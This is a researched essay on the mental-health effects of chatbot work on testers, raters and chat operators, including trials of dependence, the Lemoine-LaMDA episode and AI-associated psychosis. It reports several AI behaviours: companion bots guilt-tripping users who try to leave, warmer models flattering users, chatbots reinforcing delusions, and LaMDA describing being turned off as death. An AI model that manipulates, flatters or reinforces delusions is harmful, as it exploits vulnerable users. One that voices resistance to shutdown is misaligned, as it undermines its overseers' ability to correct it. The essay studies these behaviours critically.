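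Continuity and long hours probably help attachment form. A chatbot that has stored yesterday's conversation can ask how the job interview went. The Star's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2026) describes Ayrin, who spent up to 56 hours a week with Leo, a boyfriend she had created on ChatGPT. Leo helped her study for nursing exams, encouraged her at the gym and took part in her sexual fantasies.

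Companion apps also try to keep users from leaving. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), the developer Noé Campo describes an automatic system that emails users who have been silent for several days, with messages such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analyzed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found that 37.4% of the chatbots' replies used guilt, fear of missing out or similar pressure.

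### What testers' work has in common with companionship

Testers often spend as much time with chatbots as heavy users do. On one companion app, the average user spent about 30 minutes a day and the top 1% spent three or four hours, according to its developer. A full-time tester could exceed even the higher figure by the middle of a workday.

The other conditions depend on the task. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes testing by more than 100 outside red-teamers between March and June 2024. The first ten could send only single requests to an early version, with no follow-ups, so they had little chance to form a relationship with it. In the last phase, 65 people held long spoken conversations with near-final versions through a phone app, much as customers would. OpenAI kept changing the model during the testing, so a red-teamer who liked one version might not have been able to use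 it again.

Red-teamers usually write as an invented person and want the model to behave badly, so they reveal little about themselves and see it at its worst. Participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* were among the exceptions, because they drew on their own experience of a stereotype when they attacked chatbots. Raters who compare several answers to one message have a different safeguard against attachment, because seeing that the model could just as easily have answered differently makes it harder to think of it as one person with settled feelings.

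The risk of attachment is probably highest for workers who test companion products in long conversations, because their job is to do what an attached user does. Chat operators differ because they perform affection for real customers.

### Accounts from testers and AI company staff

The most direct evidence is a short passage in the GPT-4o system card. During early testing, including red-teaming and tests by OpenAI staff, people used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed benign but wanted to study what happens over longer periods. It did not report how many people used such language or whether any were upset. The red-teamers' assigned topics included anthropomorphism, the habit of treating software as human, so some may have written a sentimental farewell only to see how the model replied.

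Anthropic's staff seem to have been fond of Claude Opus 3, which the company retired in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* calls the model "beloved by many users" inside and outside Anthropic, and gives this as one reason for keeping it available to paying customers. This is weak evidence of attachment among workers, because a company has an interest in describing its product as lovable, and people can love software without suffering when it is retired.

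Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also attended a funeral for an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in a San Francisco warehouse in August 2025, according to Government Technology's *Which recently retired AI model had a real funeral?* Fans left flowers in front of a shrouded mannequin, gave eulogies and ended with a resurrection ritual in mock Latin. The event sounds at least partly like a party, and attending it does not prove that anyone was grieving.

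Customers have shown stronger feelings. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that when many of them objected to losing GPT-4o, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that their attachment felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. OpenAI had by then restored the model temporarily, and it later set a final retirement date of February 13, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Contractors have less influence than customers. A rater can lose a model overnight when a client cancels the project, and an NDA may prevent the rater from telling anyone which model it was.

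Workers involved with a companion product have reported discomfort instead. Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that xAI required its tutors to supply recordings of their faces and voices to train animated companions. Tutors who complied reportedly disliked how sexualized the resulting "girlfriend" was. *When Testing AI Tests Us* lists guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers but does not mention attachment. This omission is not strong evidence that attachment doesn't occur, because people asked about trauma have little reason to mention affection and may find it embarrassing.

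Some AI company staff report loneliness, which could make them more likely to bond with a model. Fiona Fung leads the engineers who build Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. In *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'* (Rogelberg, 2026), Fung says the team noticed the loneliness once everyone was working mostly with AI agents. Anthropic responded with hackathons and lunches where people program in pairs. At Meta, members of a 6,500-person group that works on improving the company's models complained of menial tasks and little contact with colleagues. Neither group said that a model had replaced their contact with colleagues.

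### A month of ChatGPT for $100

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of the two trials, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked Americans to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid $100 to those who finished. They randomly assigned each person to typed conversation, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the participant liked.

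Their measure of emotional dependence, adapted from a scale for human relationships, covers how much a person needs the chatbot and suffers when separated from it. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people had almost no dependence.

Participants who talked longer were more dependent at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. An increase of one standard deviation in daily time went with 0.10 points more dependence, about a seventh of the standard deviation in the first week's scores. Longer use also went with slightly more loneliness (0.03 points on a four-point scale), less contact with other people (0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 5) and more compulsive use (0.04 points). All four associations are small, though very unlikely to be due to chance.

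The trial's results also don't show that talking to the chatbot for longer causes dependence. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and someone who is becoming dependent will probably talk longer. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether a month of ChatGPT left people better or worse off than they would have been without it. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled stayed in the final sample, and people who disliked the chatbot or found it upsetting may have dropped out.

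The randomized comparison of topics is more relevant to workers, whose tasks are mostly impersonal. For the same daily time, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly less dependent (by 0.06 points) than those who chose their own. Dependence rose more steeply with daily time among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who chose their own. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot to make decisions and solve problems without confiding in it. If so, keeping testers away from intimate subjects would not fully protect them.

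Typing seemed riskier than speaking. After the researchers adjusted for daily time spent, participants with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower for dependence than those who typed, and participants with the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower. But people with the expressive voice also talked longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4. The adjustment removed any dependence that arose because the voice kept people talking, so it may make voice look safer than it is.

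The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for 28 minutes. A tester who spends six hours a day in conversation has about 13 times the heaviest user's exposure. The trial can't establish whether dependence would keep rising over those hours or level off once the novelty wears off.

### Making the chatbot warmer or colder

The second trial changed the chatbot's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults and paid them £12 an hour, plus bonuses, to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. More than 90% of those who started stayed until the end.

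A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers, *v*, that makes the model's answers more relationship-seeking when added, with more warmth, humor, simulated emotion and talk about itself. At one stage of the calculation, they added λ*v* to the model's numbers, *h*. The model behaved normally at λ = 0, was most relationship-seeking at +1, and was cold and formal at −1. Each participant had one of five λ settings throughout. The researchers call λ the dose, so a higher dose means a friendlier model, not more hours of use.

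Every Friday, participants rated how they felt about the model on scales from 0 to 100. The table compares people who had the two warm settings with people who had the two cold ones. The last row comes from a single question at the end of the month.

| Measure | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
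| Relying on the model or wanting its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Participants did not choose their setting, so the warmth must have caused these differences. The differences are modest, and they come from a comparison with a deliberately cold model. The difference between a warm model and an ordinary one would probably be smaller. Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at the warmest setting, perhaps because people found such eagerness off-putting in software. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

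Half the participants discussed emotional and personal subjects and half discussed British politics. The subject affected reliance more than the model's manner did, with a gap of 8.6 points that grew over the month. This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that personal topics were associated with less dependence. But the trials were designed to answer different questions and compared personal talk with different alternatives, so it is unclear how far they disagree.

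Giving the model memory made little difference on most measures. Half the participants had a model with summaries of their earlier conversations, and half had one that started afresh each day. A warm manner alone made people think the model was personalized to them. Starting each task with a blank conversation may therefore protect testers less than one would expect, although everyone in the trial kept the same model for a month.

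Over the four weeks, participants' enjoyment and their wish to continue diverged. At the first session, they found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. End-of-week sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all settings, mostly because of a jump in the final week. The researchers attribute this to the approaching loss of the model. But participants were also about to lose an easy paid task that 93% of them said they had enjoyed, which may explain some of the sadness. A worker's distress at the end of a contract would be just as hard to interpret.

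To check these ratings against behavior, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. In a separate trial with a single conversation, the odds of a goodbye were half as high, which implies a rate of about 28%. Much of this may be politeness, since many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning that they came to want the model more while liking it less. This describes two trends and is not a diagnosis. About 68% of participants wanted the model more over time and about 41% liked it less, so 28% would have shown both if the trends were unrelated. The comparison between people randomly assigned warm or cold models is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed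 emotional subjects, it was one more for every 11.

Warm models had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing after a month. The participants had talked to the models for less than three and a half hours in total, which a tester could exceed in a day.

### Why workers may differ from users

Paid participants are a better guide to workers than Ayrin is, because they did not seek out a companion. People who do may be lonelier to begin with, and stories about them probably exaggerate the risk to someone who only wants a job. Besides talking to the model, testers look for mistakes and report them, and a supervisor may notice if they behave oddly. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it (0.13 points for each standard deviation of trust). If trust is part of the cause, training people to distrust a model's answers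 might help protect them.

Other differences suggest that testers may be at greater risk than trial participants. Participants could leave with little to lose, and Kirk and colleagues gave them a button to report harm, weekly information and a long debriefing. A tester who needs the income has to come back the next day even if the conversations have begun to feel too important. Many testers work at home under an NDA, so they may have only the model to discuss the day's work with.

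Some workers will already have an AI companion when they start the job. A third of the British participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and heavy AI users were far more likely to have done so. In the American trial, people who had already used companion chatbots became more dependent on ChatGPT.

### Fondness, dependence and judgment

Being fond of a model or spending long hours with it is not a disorder. Ayrin eventually stopped talking to Leo because she had found something more fulfilling. Sarah, the pseudonymous subject of Out's *Her AI girlfriend became 'like a drug' that consumed her life*, lost sleep, forgot to eat and missed work. These problems, more than the strength of her feelings, make her case one of harmful dependence.

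The same signs may be harder to spot in a tester. Missing work is a warning sign for most people, but a tester who can't leave a chatbot alone may look unusually diligent. Clearer signs would be continuing to talk to the model unpaid after a shift, sleeping badly because of it, or starting to avoid friends.

Attachment could also distort the work. A rater might score a favorite model too generously, or a red-teamer might hesitate to attack it. Kirk and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, because participants liked the warm models more but did not rate them as more helpful. But raters often have to give one overall preference instead of judging helpfulness separately, and liking could easily influence it. In the researchers' automated tests, the warmer settings also made the model more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear (sycophancy). A rater who likes a warm model could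 therefore reward flattery without noticing, and RLHF would then train the next version to flatter more.

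## Confusion about what the model is and who is human

Chatbot work can confuse people in three ways. Some workers don't know whether they are talking to a person or a program, or whether the other side thinks they are a person or a program. Some play an invented character for so long that they lose touch with their own identity. Others become convinced that a model is conscious. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan chat operator, describes the first two kinds of confusion. The best-known example of the third is Blake Lemoine, an engineer who came to believe that a model he was testing for Google was conscious.

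### A chat operator who may have been playing a machine

Asia earned $0.05 for each message he sent as one of his three to five personas, and a dashboard kept a running count. He might play Jessica, a 24-year-old lesbian student, and Joe, a 30-year-old gay man from Florida, on the same day. The company, New Media Services, did not always tell him a persona's sex or race, so he had to work them out from earlier messages. Asia is a straight, married man with young children, and he helped run services at his church.

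Customers sometimes asked whether he was real, or asked questions that seemed designed to catch a bot. He took this to mean that some of them thought they were talking to an AI companion. When he later read about such products, he began to suspect that the company was using his messages to train one. He then wondered whether the customers had already paid for an AI girlfriend and he, a man, was writing her messages.

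Asia could not check, because he did not know what customers saw on their screens. Each operator's messages carried a code, so he could tell where a colleague had stopped and he had started, but customers apparently saw messages from one person. He guessed that another platform between him and the customers hid the handovers.

Each possibility troubled him for a different reason. If the customers believed in Jessica, he was deceiving lonely people who wanted a real relationship. If they thought they had bought software, they were confiding things they may not have wanted any human to read. And if his messages were training a model, he was teaching it to manipulate people and helping to make himself redundant.

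Asia suspects that his work was used to train AI, but the company never confirmed this. He points out that it recorded every message and tracked how fast he replied and what kept customers engaged. A chat service that pays by the message would probably keep the same records just to manage its staff. The company also tested operators from time to time to make sure they were not bots. It may have wanted human writing to train a model, or it may only have wanted to stop operators from automating their work.

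Other descriptions of his job are more definite than the evidence allows. In the preface to his testimony, Asia writes that much of his work involved "impersonating and training AI companions," and Koebler introduces him as the human labor behind AI sex bots. But in the summary of the testimony, *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, Asia writes only that he "began to suspect" this and that many of his colleagues believed it too.

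### Forgetting who he was

One of the company's bot checks frightened Asia more than anything a customer wrote. When asked to prove that he was human, he panicked and defended the persona he was playing. He said he was a real woman and wrote about his periods, his dates and his feelings about men. He could have passed the check as himself, because it had nothing to do with gender.

Asia took this as a sign of how far the role had taken over. He had already begun to wonder whether he was acting or turning into the people he played, and he writes that he has felt out of touch with himself ever since. A less alarming explanation is that he answered out of habit under pressure. The company forbade operators to reveal anything true about themselves, and Asia had practiced staying in character for months while it measured his performance. Both explanations may be true, since a habit this strong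 could well weaken a person's sense of who they are.

The confusion also affected his life outside work. His wife thought he was fixing broken servers, but he was telling strangers he loved them, a few meters from where she and the children slept. In the mornings he wondered whether what he told her was just another script. He withdrew from his family and felt like a fraud in church.

This account rests on Asia and the seven colleagues he interviewed. One colleague told him that the job had damaged her morals and her church ministry. Another concluded that "Love is fake" after a partner left with their two-year-old son. These remarks support what Asia writes about guilt and broken relationships, but only Asia describes forgetting who he was. He chose whom to interview, and he now campaigns for data workers as secretary general of the Data Labelers Association. This doesn't make his description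 of his own experience unreliable, but nobody knows how common it is for chat operators to lose track of their identity in this way.

### The engineer who called LaMDA sentient

In the fall of 2021, Blake Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI group, signed up to check whether LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot, used discriminatory language or hate speech. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reports that Lemoine, who was also a Christian mystic priest, asked LaMDA about religion and noticed that it brought up its own rights and personhood. He kept talking to it out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said in an NPR interview carried in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). He had exchanged thousands of messages with LaMDA by the time he concluded that it was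 sentient, according to CNN (2022).

An argument about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics impressed Lemoine most. Under this law, a robot must protect itself unless doing so would mean disobeying or harming a human. Lemoine thought that building robots to follow it amounted to building mechanical slaves. LaMDA generated a question about how a butler differs from a slave. He answered that a butler gets paid, and LaMDA generated the reply that it did not need money because it was an AI. Lemoine saw this reply as self-awareness about its needs.

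In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior managers a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" It included an exchange in which LaMDA said being turned off would be "exactly like death for me." Two of the managers looked into his claims and rejected them. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. Google put him on leave in June, and he went to the press. Before he lost access, he asked a mailing list of 200 colleagues to take good care of LaMDA, which he called "a sweet kid," but no one responded. In July Google dismissed him for breaking its employment and data security policies.

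The main problem with Lemoine's evidence is that LaMDA may have fitted its answers to the person asking. When Tiku, a reporter, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it was a dialog agent. Lemoine explained that Tiku had never treated it like a person, so it thought Tiku wanted a robot. But if that answer was fitted to the reporter, LaMDA's claims to have a soul might have been fitted to Lemoine, a priest who was asking about souls. Thousands more messages would not fix this, because each could have been fitted to him in the same way.

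Lemoine told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not a scientist, and then tried to prove it by experiment. In one set of experiments, quoted by the technology site Futurism, he tested whether LaMDA's behavior matched its statements about being anxious. He reported that it did, and that under enough stress LaMDA broke a rule against giving religious advice. Futurism reasonably objected that people in stories often break down under stress, so a model trained on human writing could imitate that behavior as well as the words.

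Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it appeared to be alive. If so, people who test a fluent chatbot seldom come to believe this, or at least seldom say so. Staff who privately agreed with Lemoine had good reason to keep quiet after seeing what happened to him. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the two managers who rejected Lemoine's claim, had a similar impression of the system. He had written in the Economist about talking to LaMDA, saying "I felt the ground shift under my feet." He argued that neural networks were moving toward consciousness, but he did not conclude that LaMDA was already a person.

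Nothing in these accounts suggests that Lemoine was mentally ill. Guterl, who met him that summer, did not find him disconnected from reality (*How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine*, 2022). Lemoine gave reasons for his view and stuck to it. The next spring, Fortune (2023) quoted him saying he believed such systems could suffer and feel joy. He lost his job and faced a good deal of mockery. He had also grown fond of LaMDA, and wrote "I miss you" to it on his blog. By early 2023, more people were raising similar concerns about Microsoft's chatbot, but he did not feel vindicated and wrote in an essay, "It's just tragic" (quoted in Bove, *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient*, 2023).

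### Does more use lead to more belief?

Lemoine's opinion is less unusual among the public than it was at Google. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a scholarly review, cites a survey in which most American participants attributed at least some inner experience to language models. People more familiar with AI did so more. Using chatbots may lead people to believe that chatbots are conscious, or people who already think of a chatbot as someone may enjoy talking to it more. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. In its account of the research, the University of Waterloo leaves tracking changes in the same people over time to future studies.

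Kirk and colleagues paid British adults to talk to a model for a few minutes every weekday for a month. By the end, participants' beliefs about AI consciousness in general had shifted, although the paper's abstract does not give the direction. Participants with a warmer model also saw it as relatively more of a friend and less of a tool. Beliefs about what AI is can therefore change within weeks, even when conversations are brief.

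Someone who spends the day cataloging a chatbot's contradictions may instead find it less like a person than a casual user does, but no survey seems to have asked raters or red-teamers about this. The task probably matters, because according to the same review, a model seems more conscious to people when it writes emotionally, refers to its own past or adds phrases such as "I might be wrong." Testers of companion products see a lot of such writing.

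### A considered view is not a symptom

According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), most experts on AI and consciousness see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious, while others consider the evidence inconclusive. The paper also warns that people can say the same thing but mean it differently. A tester who says the model is upset today may believe it, may be entertaining the idea, or may be using shorthand for a run of gloomy answers. The tester has a belief about consciousness only in the first case, and a supervisor who overhears the remark cannot tell which case it is.

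Philosophers and some AI company staff seriously study whether language models have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines the dispute between "inflationists," who think people are right to attribute at least some mental states to language models, and "deflationists," who think all such attributions are mistaken. The claim that a model has some mental states, such as knowing a fact, is much weaker than the claim that it can suffer. The paper criticizes arguments meant to debunk the idea of minds in these models, and two of its four authors work at Google. It would be strange for an employer to treat an interest in these questions as a sign of illness when its own researchers publish on them.

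The Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* points out that psychiatrists do not normally count a widely held idea as a delusion, however odd it seems to outsiders. If most people attribute some experience to chatbots, that belief alone cannot be enough for a diagnosis.

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, takes much the same position in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*. Sarma is developing a questionnaire for problematic chatbot use that asks whether people think the chatbot has real feelings or consciousness. It also asks whether they hide their use, have tried and failed to stop, can no longer complete tasks without the chatbot, or prefer it to family and friends. Sarma thinks none of these is necessarily a problem on its own, but a combination may be.

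### Delusions after long conversations

Some people lose touch with reality during long exchanges with a chatbot. This is popularly called "AI psychosis," which is not a recognized diagnosis. Psychosis can involve hallucinations, disorganized thinking, and delusions (false beliefs that a person holds despite clear evidence against them).

Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* summarizes a review of 17 cases from media reports by researchers at King's College London and their colleagues. Three themes recurred: a revelation about the true nature of reality, a belief that the AI was sentient or divine, and a romantic or other attachment to it. The people had clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thoughts, so their condition did not look like schizophrenia. Because the review covered only cases that had reached the news, it is a poor guide to what is typical.

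People have long had delusions about new technology, such as radios that listen to them or satellites that spy on them. Unlike a radio, a chatbot answers the user, and it often agrees and adds detail, in what the researcher Hamilton Morrin calls "a sort of echo chamber for one." Dupré (2026) reports in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that an analysis of delusional users' chat logs found that chatbots frequently reinforced their beliefs, including dangerous ones. Doctors also tested ChatGPT with messages like those a psychotic person might write. According to Psychiatric News, every version they tried gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers too often to be acceptable in medicine.

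### How common are such cases?

The best clinical count comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where researchers searched patients' records for terms such as "ChatGPT." *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that they classed 28 of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, or about 1 in 7,700. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of having used a chatbot. A preprint of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, adds 17 psychotic patients whose conversations with AI seemed neutral.

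The Vanderbilt count is probably too low, because a search of medical notes misses people who never saw a doctor and patients whose doctors didn't ask about chatbots or didn't write down the answer.

Astral Codex Ten tried to reach those people by asking its readers about their friends. The blog invited readers to take a survey without revealing the subject. The 4,156 who took it reported 77 cases among their families, co-workers and 100 closest friends. The post assumes that each reader was describing about 150 people, or 623,400 in all, which gives a rate of roughly 1 in 8,000 over the year or so that chatbots had been popular. It rounds this to 1 in 10,000. To test the method, the survey also asked how many of these people had an identical twin or were named Michael, and the answers were close to the true rates. But it is much easier to know a friend's name than to know whether the friend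 has become delusional.

Sixty of the cases were clear enough to sort and seemed to fit the topic:

| What the reader reported about the person | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder | 19 |
| Had another major risk factor, such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factor, with odd new beliefs but a mostly normal life | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and now apparently psychotic | 6 |

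Only the last group fits the common fear that a chatbot will drive a healthy person mad. It makes up a tenth of the cases, so the post estimates the strict rate at about 1 in 100,000 a year. That estimate depends on six people and on what their friends happened to know about their medical history. The looser rate also counts people with odd beliefs, including some who were otherwise mostly well and whose only symptom may have been the belief that an AI had "awoken".

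The two studies' similar figures, 1 in 7,700 and 1 in 8,000, are a coincidence and do not confirm each other. One is a proportion of psychiatric patients over more than three years, and the other is a rough yearly rate among readers' acquaintances, most of whom are presumably not in psychiatric care.

### Cause, trigger or symptom

Sarma prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" because heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness. Similarly, one of Sarma's patients showers a lot when manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Chatbots might also worsen an episode or bring it on sooner. Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot could cause psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but does not rule it out.

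The Vanderbilt results mostly support the idea that chatbots make an existing problem worse. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and rarely that it had set off new ones. Yet 17 of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 8 in a second group of 28 who had delusions about AI but no known chatbot use. Co-investigator Julia Sheffield said that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers," which a chatbot always provides. A patient whose illness is just beginning may not know they are at risk, and an employer who asked about psychiatric history would not find out either.

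The researchers also noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular contributed to the cases, because more people were using chatbots by then and news reports had given doctors a reason to ask about them.

Sleep loss may be an important part of the process. Astral Codex Ten describes a cycle in which an exciting delusion keeps a person awake, and the lack of sleep makes their thinking more delusional. Long hours with a chatbot could start this cycle as well as result from it. PsyPost mentions a man who talked to a chatbot for up to 16 hours a day and came to believe he was living in a simulation.

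### One case linked to paid work

Only one of the published cases has a clear link to paid work. In *Machine Madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe a 41-year-old American, "Mr A," who did freelance work with AI. He wrote about subjects such as "ritual thermodynamics" and used AI to answer questions, compile data and generate symbols. One of these reminded him of a symbol from his childhood. He worked longer and longer hours and slept very little. While staying at a hotel after an argument with his parents, he became convinced that unseen forces were targeting him because of this work and called the police.

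Mr A also used cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone, and drugs had made him psychotic before. Caldwell and Ho attribute his condition largely to drugs but think AI probably made it worse, because he felt compelled to give up sleep to work with it. He was using AI for his own projects, not working as a rater, red-teamer or chat operator, and had no supervisor to set his hours or notice what was happening.

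The lack of cases among testers is weak evidence that the work is safe. Up to 12,000 people may rate Google's AI products. At the looser rate of 1 case per 10,000 people a year, about one of them would become ill each year even if the work carried no extra risk. At the strict rate, there would be one case every eight years. If the work tripled the risk, the looser rate would produce three or four cases a year, but these would be spread over several contractors whose staff have signed NDAs, so probably nobody would notice. Because some cases would occur anyway, a single case in a rater would not show that the job had caused it.

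### Guilt toward models

Red-teamers insult, trick and pressure models, so those who think a model might suffer have a reason to feel guilty. There seem to be no published accounts of testers becoming distressed for this reason. The guilt red-teamers have described is about writing vile material, or about the people it concerns.

Lemoine comes closest. He believed LaMDA had feelings, and he set out to make it nervous to see whether it would break its rules. "I was able to abuse the AI's emotions," he wrote. He worried about what would happen to LaMDA in his absence, but in the published extracts he expresses no remorse about these experiments. Perhaps he thought the experiments were justified because they might prove LaMDA needed protection.

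As with attachment, researchers may have missed such guilt because they did not ask about it. Testers can feel it without firmly believing that the model suffers. Participants in the virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment reacted to hurting a woman they knew to be artificial, and a tester could likewise feel uneasy when a chatbot begs to be left alone. That unease may fade once the tester remembers how easily a user's prompts can produce such pleas. If a tester has thought about the matter and still considers suffering possible, the discomfort is a moral objection to the task, which counseling would not address.

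### What employers tell their staff

A Google team that included ethicists and technologists reviewed Lemoine's concerns, and the company told him there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "and lots of evidence against it." It is unclear whether Google had prepared its testers for the question of sentience, though it had reason to. Two leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, said they had warned that people could come to believe the technology was sentient. A Google paper on LaMDA had also cautioned that users might confide in humanlike chatbots even when they knew the chatbots were not human.

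Lemoine told NPR that one Google vice president laughed at him and said that souls "aren't the kind of things we take seriously at Google." Google may have been right about LaMDA, but an employee who expects to be laughed at will probably raise the next doubt with someone else, or with the chatbot again.

There is little documentation of what contractors tell raters and testers about the nature of the models. Some contractors withhold even basic facts. Katya's managers at Mercor referred to the AI developer only as "the client," and a rater who does not know which model is involved cannot look up what its developer has published about it. New Media Services left Asia to guess what his customers expected and what became of his messages. The company could presumably have settled these matters of fact in a sentence, unlike the question of whether a model is conscious.

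## Protective measures and the evidence that they work

Protecting testers from what they read and watch is harder than telling them what a model is. Gonzalez and Matias found that only a few recent studies had tried to measure or improve the mental health of people who review content, although journalists valued the industry at $8 billion in 2024. Employers therefore have to rely partly on general principles of workplace safety to protect their staff.

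### Why safety specialists start with the hazard

Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures by how early they act. The *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US government's workplace safety institute (NIOSH), puts removing the hazard first and protective equipment last. The right-hand column of the table applies this order to content work by analogy.

| Step | Ordinary workplace | Content work |
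|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Let software decide, so that nobody sees the item |
| Substitution | Use a safer ink | Show a written description instead of a video |
| Engineering controls | Install barriers or ventilation | Blur pictures or mute sound |
| Administrative controls | Rotate jobs and schedule breaks | Limit hours and rotate staff |
| Protective equipment | Hand out respirators | Train workers to cope with what remains |

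NIOSH prefers the earlier steps because they require little of the worker. A factory that stops using a toxic chemical protects everyone, including untrained new employees, while a respirator protects only people who wear it properly for the whole shift. Breaks and counseling in content work have the same limitation as respirators, since a moderator who is behind on a quota may skip them.

NIOSH calls measures aimed at individuals "the very last resort" in its advice on well-being. Its model program against stress starts by removing excessive demands and bullying, and only later adds resilience training. Employers in South Australia must apply the hierarchy of controls to mental health risks, according to SafeWork SA's *SWSA guide and tool for psychosocial risk management*.

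The ranking is a rule of thumb for what works best, and a high-ranking measure such as substitution can still fail. Replacing a video with a written description, for example, may not prevent harm. One of the Kenyan labelers who read descriptions of abuse for OpenAI had recurring visions of a scene he had only read about.

### What automation removes and what it leaves

Automated moderation can protect moderators by reducing the number of harmful images they see, and software already makes most moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Whether this helps the remaining moderators depends on which items the software handles.

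Suppose 100 of every 1,000 items are disturbing. A filter handles 90% of the harmless items but only half of the disturbing ones, because they are harder to judge. Moderators then review the remaining 90 harmless items and 50 disturbing ones. The workforce as a whole sees half as much disturbing material, but a moderator who must still review 1,000 items a day now sees about 357 disturbing ones instead of 100. To keep that number at 100, the employer would have to cut the daily quota to 280 items.

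Researchers have also automated much of red-teaming. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 manual. These counts don't measure how much of the work is automated, because researchers are more likely to publish a new automated method than a routine week of manual testing. In the paper's main experiment, one model wrote 22,500 attacks on five others, and another model judged the answers.

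This kind of automation means people don't have to think up the attacks. That may matter a good deal if the strain of red-teaming comes partly from having written something vile, as the red-teamer who found a prepared list reassuring suggested. But the paper also warned that people who review automated attacks see similar material, and there can be much more of it. Someone who checked 1% of those 22,500 attacks would read 225, while the 20 Korean participants who attacked chatbots about their own universities made only 82 attempts between them.

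Automation could make a red-teamer's job more like a rater's, with less guilt and more reading. Pendse and colleagues, in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, expect the remaining manual work to get worse, because people will have to look for harms that automated methods handle badly. They have no measurements to support this, but content moderators face the same problem when automated filters leave them the harder cases.

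Some of the remaining human work requires little exposure. The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the automated attacks succeeded, and a person can write instructions without reading thousands of answers. But someone still has to check whether the model that judges the answers is right.

### Blurring, grayscale and muted sound

If a person has to look at a picture, the employer can make it less vivid by removing the color or blurring it. Color tends to increase emotional arousal, and a blur hides wounds and facial expressions. Facebook lets moderators choose either option.

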